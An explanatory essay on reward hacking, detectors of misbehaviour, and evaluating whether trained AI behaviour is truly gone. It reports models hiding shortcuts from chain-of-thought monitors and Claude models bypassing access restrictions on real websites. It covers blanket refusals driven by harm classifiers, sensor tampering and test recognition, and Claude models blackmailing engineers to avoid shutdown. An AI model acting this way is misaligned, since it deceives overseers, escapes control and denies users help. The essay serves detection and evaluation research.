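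Other experiments have also had mixed results. Cundy and Gleave describe earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by using a similar probe to choose among several responses. They also describe work by Baker and colleagues, who penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

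A later study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, raises doubts about relying on the KL penalty. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained openly available models on programming problems where the models could cheat. They found that KL penalties could make written reasoning unfaithful, meaning that it no longer reflected what the model was doing.

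One possible explanation is that the original models rarely wrote about cheating. If so, a penalty for departing from their text would keep the reasoning much the same, even as the reward for cheating changed the solutions. In the lie-detector experiment, the text itself was the behavior that mattered, so keeping it close to an honest model's text helped. The penalty may be less useful when a model acts mainly through the code it runs or the decisions it makes.

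### Working around a restriction

A model can also get past a constraint without any training against it. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real computer systems. The company divided them into four categories:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
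- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required payment or special access
- getting around the limits of a tool for retrieving web pages

Federal, state and local government agencies in the US ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

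The cases described in detail occurred during ordinary tasks, such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, most were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence. When the model couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

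This differs from training against a detector. In the Gemini run, training rewarded the model for shortcuts and penalized it for mentioning them, which changed the model itself and made silent shortcuts more common. In Anthropic's cases, the model met an obstacle during a task and found another way to get the result. It could do this without having learned any detector's weaknesses. Earlier training that rewarded finished tasks may well have encouraged this persistence, but such training favors finishing the task rather than hiding how it was done.

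The two problems therefore need different remedies, since removing a detector from training wouldn't stop a model from working around an access restriction. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network use might have prevented some of the failures. But users give models unclear tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and classifiers. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring. Its cases are incidents, not a random sample of tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often this behavior occurs.

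Repeated feedback during use can have a similar effect. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model keeps revising its work to improve a score and causes harm as a side effect, without any change to its weights. In earlier work by Pan and colleagues, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement, the tweets tended to become more toxic in 76 percent of the runs.

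### False alarms and refusals

The easiest way for a language model to satisfy a harmlessness classifier is to refuse. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so a model that refused every request would get a harm score of zero. If a nurse asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a child and the model refuses, the classifier correctly rates the reply as harmless, but the nurse doesn't get the information.

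A moderate rate of false alarms can turn into a complete refusal when the classifier supplies a penalty in training. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a refusal is worth nothing and a flagged answer costs $\lambda$. If the classifier flags a fraction $f$ of the acceptable answers on some topic, the average value of answering is

$$1-\lambda f.$$

With a penalty of 5, the model scores higher by refusing whenever the classifier flags more than 20 percent of acceptable answers. If it flags 30 percent of acceptable answers about drug doses, answering scores −0.5 on average, and a model that can't tell which answers will be flagged does best to refuse every question on the topic. It might instead learn to give answers too vague to trigger the classifier, such as advice to follow the label, which don't help the nurse either.

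A filter on finished responses blocks only the answers it flags, but false alarms can greatly outnumber violations when violations are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter flags the answers to 95 percent of dangerous requests and 1 percent of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block the answers to 95 dangerous ones and 9,999 acceptable ones, so about 99 percent of the blocked answers would be false alarms.

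Users can tell when a model has refused, but they may never find out about a missed violation. However, a company that tracks only its violation rate won't learn how many acceptable requests its model refuses. Wan and colleagues measured violations and helpfulness separately, on simulated tasks where an agent used software tools. One method they tested was a self-check, in which a model examines its own output for harm. They adapted it from a defense against malicious prompts.

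Their own method, LCO, has the model list three to five safety rules for the task and then generate several plans, which GPT-4o scores. The program combines the better plans, rewrites the weaker ones and has GPT-4o choose among the results. If every plan breaks the rules, the program stops without acting.

| Model | Unsafe behavior: no protection | Unsafe behavior: self-check | Unsafe behavior: LCO | Helpfulness: no protection | Helpfulness: self-check | Helpfulness: LCO |
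|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 6.24 | 4.57 | 6.24 |
| GPT-4 | 22.2% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.57 | 4.17 | 7.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 6.69 | 4.35 | 7.06 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 33.1% | 9.8% | 6.3% | 6.22 | 4.37 | 6.36 |

With GPT-4, the self-check and LCO had the same rate of unsafe behavior, but the self-check lowered helpfulness from 7.57 to 4.17, while LCO lowered it only to 7.28. With Qwen2.5-72B, the self-check lowered helpfulness by more than 2 points, and most of the unsafe behavior remained.

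The helpfulness score drops with any loss of ability, so part of the decline may come from tasks the agent did badly rather than refused. All four models are old, and newer ones may handle a self-check better. In the LCO tests, GPT-4o chose the plans and the closely related GPT-4 judged whether they were unsafe, so GPT-4 may have missed some of the same violations as GPT-4o. The reported rate for LCO with GPT-3.5 is 7.0 percent in the main comparison but 2.1 percent in a test of the method's separate parts.

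## Testing whether the behavior is gone

GPT-4 and GPT-4o may overlook the same unsafe plans, so GPT-4's approval is weak evidence about plans that GPT-4o chose. Any check that closely resembles the constraint signal has this weakness. A better way to judge whether a policy keeps its constraint is to:

1. write down the intended constraint as behavior that people can observe
2. choose an independent measurement, which plays no part in training or selection
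3. plot the constraint signal and the independent measurement together as optimization increases
4. change one factor at a time to find out what the behavior depends on
5. examine the highest-reward cases first.

### Comparing two measurements

"Doesn't bump into things" is too vague to test. An engineer could instead write "no part of the Roomba touches furniture at more than 5 centimeters per second", which covers the back of the robot as well as the front.

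Rules about intent are harder to test. The post *Misalignment classifiers* points out that whether misbehavior is intentional doesn't depend only on the recorded actions. The same wrong answer can be a lie from one model and a mistake from another. "The agent must not change the scoring script" is easier to check than "the agent must not cheat", but it also flags an agent that changes the script by accident.

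The independent measurement should fail in different circumstances from the sensor. A second front bumper would miss the same collisions as the first, whereas pressure-sensitive tape around the chair legs would register a hit from either end of the robot. The measurement should also be calibrated on separate data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns against calibrating scores on the examples used for training or for the final evaluation, because the calibration can then absorb part of the effect under study. For example, an engineer who adjusts the tape while watching the finished robot might set it to ignore the robot's usual knocks.

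Suppose the engineer tests the Roomba in the same room at four points in training.

| Training episodes | Average speed (cm/s) | Bumper hits per hour | Contacts on the tape per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 40 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 30 | 0 | 35 |

After 1,000 episodes, the bumper registers five of the six contacts. An engineer who compared the bumper's count with the actual number of contacts only at that point would trust its count of zero at the end. The full series shows that actual contacts fell at first and then rose as the robot learned to reverse. A similar comparison exposed the problem in Google's Gemini run, where the model mentioned shortcuts less while its solutions showed more signs of them.

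Other failures produce different patterns.

| Pattern in the results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both measurements improve and the reward holds up | The policy does less of the forbidden behavior |
| The constraint signal improves and the independent measurement doesn't | The policy has moved toward missed violations |
| Both improve, but the reward collapses | The policy avoids the task, as when a chatbot refuses everything |
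| The constraint signal stops varying, even when someone stages a violation | The sensor is broken or blocked |
| Both look good for one sample but the independent measurement worsens as the program picks from more | Missed violations are common among the highest scores |
| The independent measurement is good in tests and bad in ordinary use | The policy behaves differently when something reveals the test |

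### Changing one factor and reading the top scores

A gap between the two measurements doesn't show what caused it. The engineer can test whether reversing is responsible by blocking reverse gear and changing nothing else. If contacts drop from 35 an hour to 2, reversing accounts for most of them. The loan experiment used the same method, changing only the applicant's nationality.

The comparison is misleading if something else changes too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes a test of whether training a model on prompts where several automatic judges disagree helps. Such prompts may also be harder, or draw longer answers that are more likely to hit a length limit. One control group therefore gets the same amount of training on prompts with similar initial scores, chosen without regard to disagreement.

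Engineers can test a detector in the same way. Cundy and Gleave compared their lie detector's output for different responses to one example from their data. The output depended strongly on whether the response was true, but also partly on irrelevant features, and they could write a response by hand that exploited those features. They tested only that example and call the analysis subjective.

High-reward episodes are worth reviewing first because missed violations can be concentrated there. Suppose 50 of 10,000 episodes contain a violation, all among the 100 with the highest reward. A reviewer who reads those 100 will see all 50 violations, while one who reads 100 at random has about a 40 percent chance of seeing any. A random sample is still needed to estimate the overall violation rate.

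NIST, the US standards agency, found this kind of problem in tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that models must fix. Later versions of the software already contained the fixes, and OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, sometimes downloaded the latest version and read the answer. Copied and original fixes can both pass a test that only runs the repaired code, but a person who reads the transcript can tell them apart. The agency's AI evaluators now include transcript review among their practices for detecting cheating.

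Testers can search too hard for violations. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* cautions that, with enough optimization, people might be able to make any model look misaligned. A report of a violation should therefore include the number of attempts needed to produce the violation.

### How much a clean record proves

If a policy breaks the intended constraint with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

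$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A run of 300 trials without a violation is compatible with a violation rate of up to 1 percent. A single violation would raise that bound to about 1.6 percent.

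The trials must be independent. If an engineer drives the robot 30 times in each of ten rooms, and its behavior depends almost entirely on the room, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 300. The upper bound for ten clean trials is 26 percent.

The measurement must also catch the violations that occur. The essay *Calibrating alignment evals* compares two tests with a 97 percent pass rate, one that detects 60 percent of violations and one that detects 99 percent. If neither test raises false alarms, the actual violation rates are 5 percent and about 3 percent. If a test finds no violations in $n$ trials, the upper bound on the violation rate becomes $3/(ns)$, where $s$ is the share of violations the test detects. With 300 trials and a share of 60 percent, the bound is 1.7 percent. Testers can estimate $s$ by staging violations or by using models deliberately trained to have a known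 fault.

Further optimization makes the bound obsolete because the trials measured a policy that has changed. Adding a search can also invalidate the bound, even if the policy stays the same, because picking the best of many responses can make rare violations frequent. The trials therefore have to test the whole system, with the search at full strength.

Choosing a policy by its test result is also a form of selection. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a robot 300 times each, and every version has a violation rate of 1 percent. Each version has a 4.9 percent chance of showing no violations, so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will show none. If the company picks that version, it needs to test it in 300 new trials.

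The bound also fails if the policy can recognize the test, as Charles Ofria's digital organisms did when they played dead. *Stated values, revealed habits*, an essay on measuring how AI systems behave, contrasts tests of ability with tests of conduct. Knowing that an ethical dilemma is a test can change the response, while the same knowledge doesn't help anyone solve a math problem.

A policy that still breaks the constraint can pass testing even if it doesn't recognize every test. Suppose it recognizes 95 percent of tests and obeys the constraint in those, but breaks it 10 percent of the time otherwise. Its violation rate in testing is only 0.5 percent, so it has a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a violation.

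### Eliciting latent knowledge

For some tasks, nobody has a good independent measurement. The most detailed information about what happened may then be inside an AI model. Getting a model to report such information when people can't check the answer is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

The usual example is a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. Engineers train a model to predict the camera's picture after any sequence of actions, then use it to choose a plan. The model predicts a picture of a diamond both for a plan that locks the door and for one that lets a thief take the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens. A program that selects plans by their predicted pictures can't tell these outcomes apart.

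However, the predictor may compute the two pictures differently, tracking a diamond that stays put in one case and a photograph in the other. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, hopes to detect this difference. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the reason the model predicts a diamond on examples without tampering, then testing whether the same reason applies to a new example.

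The strategy fails if the two ways of producing the prediction differ but no practical method can distinguish them. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this possibility with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test takes a number $n$ and a smaller number $a$, divides $a^n$ by $n$, and passes $n$ if the remainder is $a$. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail quickly. For example, $2^{15}$ divided by 15 leaves 8 instead of 2, so 15 isn't prime.

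A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561 = 3\times11\times17$. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors, all divide 560. A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself.

There are 78,498 primes below one million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so the test is an excellent sensor for ordinary use. But if a program must find a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every $a$, anything it finds will be a Carmichael number, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. Similarly, a plan to protect the diamond may also have to meet a demand that is hard to satisfy honestly and easy to satisfy by fooling the camera.

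Better tests for primes exist. The Rabin–Miller test looks for a number strictly between 1 and $n-1$ whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. If $n$ is prime, there is no such number. For 561, the test finds 67, since $67^2=4{,}489=8\times561+1$, so 561 can't be prime. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before they had better ones, and a learning process might likewise find a good predictor without finding any way to tell a real diamond from a photograph of one.

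ARC knew of no function that two clearly different mechanisms could satisfy without some efficient way to tell which was at work. It still saw only about a 20 percent chance that a general rule of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It argued that failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence when nobody has defined "different mechanisms" precisely.

If no efficient method exists, rewarding honest answers won't help, because the model can't learn to give them. Examining its internal workings won't help either. ARC's fallback is to make tampering harder than the task itself, with many redundant sensors and AI systems that look for weaknesses in them. ARC finds this worrying, because safety would then depend on the defenders staying ahead of systems that would tamper if they could.

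### A benchmark for detecting tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, turned the diamond example into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four datasets of text examples. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome that the detectors never receive in training.

| Dataset | What the text contains | Measurements | True outcome | Training examples |
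|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | Its shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description includes "Diamond" | The diamond is still there | 25,000 in each of eight versions |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The company has the money | 3,825 |
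| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditions that trigger changes to it | Whether the changed passage has positive emotions, predictions and a movie reference | The last condition holds | 5,313 |
| Function correctness | A program, its description and some test cases | Whether it passes each test | The program is correct | 113,560 |

Each dataset has a *trusted* part, with simple examples where the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* part, where they can be wrong. In one untrusted diamond example, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and makes the vault always report the right shine and description. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements still indicate that it's there. Roger and colleagues call this kind of missed violation a fake positive.

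They first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried five methods for turning it into a detector of missed violations, most of which train a probe on its internal activations:

- A probe trained on trusted examples learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive. The hope is that it picks up the true outcome.
- *Probing for evidence of tampering* separates trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering.
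- *Dirtiness probing* separates trusted from untrusted examples when all the measurements are positive. It relies on tampered examples being stranger than genuine ones.
- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on trusted examples.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model itself. It leaves out the combined prediction for untrusted examples with all measurements positive, so that the model is less likely to learn to count tampering as success.

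Two simple baselines train the model to predict the measurements, one using only the trusted examples and the other using all of them.

The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random genuine success above a random missed violation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In a test with a small code model on the diamond data, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues then set a cutoff for the two probes without using the true outcomes, aiming to let through 5 percent of missed violations. The probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent.

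Probing for evidence of tampering was also the best method on the stories, though far from perfect. Some simpler methods tended to rank missed violations above real successes. On the text properties, probing for tampering beat the baselines but did much worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes. On function correctness, no method clearly beat the baselines.

The base models were part of the problem, since they predicted the combined measurements with scores of 0.93 for diamonds and 0.91 for stories, but only 0.75 for text properties and 0.80 for programs. The last two datasets also lack clear traces of failed tampering. If someone hacks one of two cameras, the pictures disagree, which is good evidence of tampering, but a program that passes four tests and fails a fifth may just contain an ordinary mistake.

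The detectors may have succeeded on the diamond data by relying more on patterns in the generated examples than on what the code did. Their scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced the Python keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. The datasets were also fixed, and no agent was trying to evade detection. Roger and colleagues recommended testing the detectors against agents trained to do so.

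### What later work achieved

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) returned to the diamonds and stories. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite from the original study. This may not be progress, since they suspect that small differences in training explain the gap and warn against comparing the two sets of numbers directly.

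Their own method, ACE, trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted examples and disagree confidently on some of the untrusted ones. One should learn whether the diamond is there, and the other whether the measurements indicate a diamond. When they disagree, the diamond is presumably missing, because in these data tampering never occurs when the outcome is good. ACE scored within 0.01 of the best method on diamonds and well above the baselines on stories. It doesn't use the untrusted measurements, so it might still work against an agent that never leaves traces of failed tampering.

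Related work used models that answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and apply a flawed rule when it mentions Bob. Detectors learned from easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob questions in a harder set. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average score of 0.95 with a simple method. But every normal example contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the name.

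Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used 16 names of each kind and gave the test questions different names from the detectors' training examples. With one method and one model, the scores didn't improve on any task except modular addition, and they often fell by a lot. The best average score among the many detectors was 0.936 with Mistral 7B and 0.791 with Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful when little is at stake but aren't ready for high-stakes use.

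Few researchers used the tampering benchmark, although its data and code were public, and its paper had only two citations well after publication. Oliver Daniels-Koch, who led the ACE study, asked in *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform* why Redwood had stopped this kind of work. He guessed that Redwood preferred its research on controlling untrusted models, that the approach looked unpromising, or that ARC was already working on it. He also struggled to name important tasks whose measurements are reliable whenever nobody tampers with them, and a tampering detector is of little use without such measurements.

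### Training on the detector or holding it out

Daniels-Koch describes several uses for a working tampering detector. Developers could penalize whatever it flags during training, or they could leave the detector out of training and pause the system when it raises an alarm.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post, argues for holding the detector out of training. Suppose someone asks passers-by to translate a phrase into French until one succeeds. That person probably speaks French. But if a poster offers a million pounds to the first person who can say the phrase in French, the first passer-by can look up the translation and collect the money. The test is the same, but announcing it gives people who don't speak French a reason to prepare for it.

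A weak detector isn't much use even when held out. If 1 percent of candidate models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, only about 2 percent of the models that pass are aligned.

The main argument for training on a detector is that checking a model doesn't improve it. When a finished model fails the check, its developer has to train another, which may be very expensive. Redwood Research notes that developers could study how to remove misalignment by iterating or training against detectors, and that this is more useful when the detectors are robust. Training with Cundy and Gleave's lie detector produced honest models under some conditions. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the 2025 post, adds that ordinary training already includes many imperfect measures of alignment. It recommends training on some measures and holding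 others back, because how well developers can measure alignment later depends on the ones held back.

A passing result from a detector provides much less information if the developer trained on that detector. Suppose good policies pass 95 percent of the time in each case.

| | Good policies before the check | Bad policies that pass | All policies that pass | Good policies among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
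| Detector held out | 50% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Training taught only evasion | 50% | 90% | 92.5% | 51% |
| Training taught mostly good behavior | 80% | 90% | 94% | 81% |

Training that teaches good behavior is valuable because it produces far more good policies and the developer discards fewer. But the detector's pass rates after the two kinds of training are 92.5 and 94 percent, so the developer can hardly tell from them which kind took place and needs another measurement.

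Anthropic tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas, in which they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model on similar cases improved its test score but not its results on separate audits. Training a model on a quite different task, advising people on their own ethical dilemmas, reduced its misbehavior on the test to about zero. Without the audits, researchers could have mistaken the gain from training on similar cases for a general improvement.

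Developers can therefore train against one detector and reserve another that works differently for the check. For example, they can use a probe for training and human investigation for the check. To test whether the two are different enough, they can train a model with a known fault against the first detector, then measure how much of the faulty behavior remains and how much of that the second detector still catches. The reserved detector also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each time developers change the training in response to its result and test again, they select for policies that pass it, even if its score never enters the reward.
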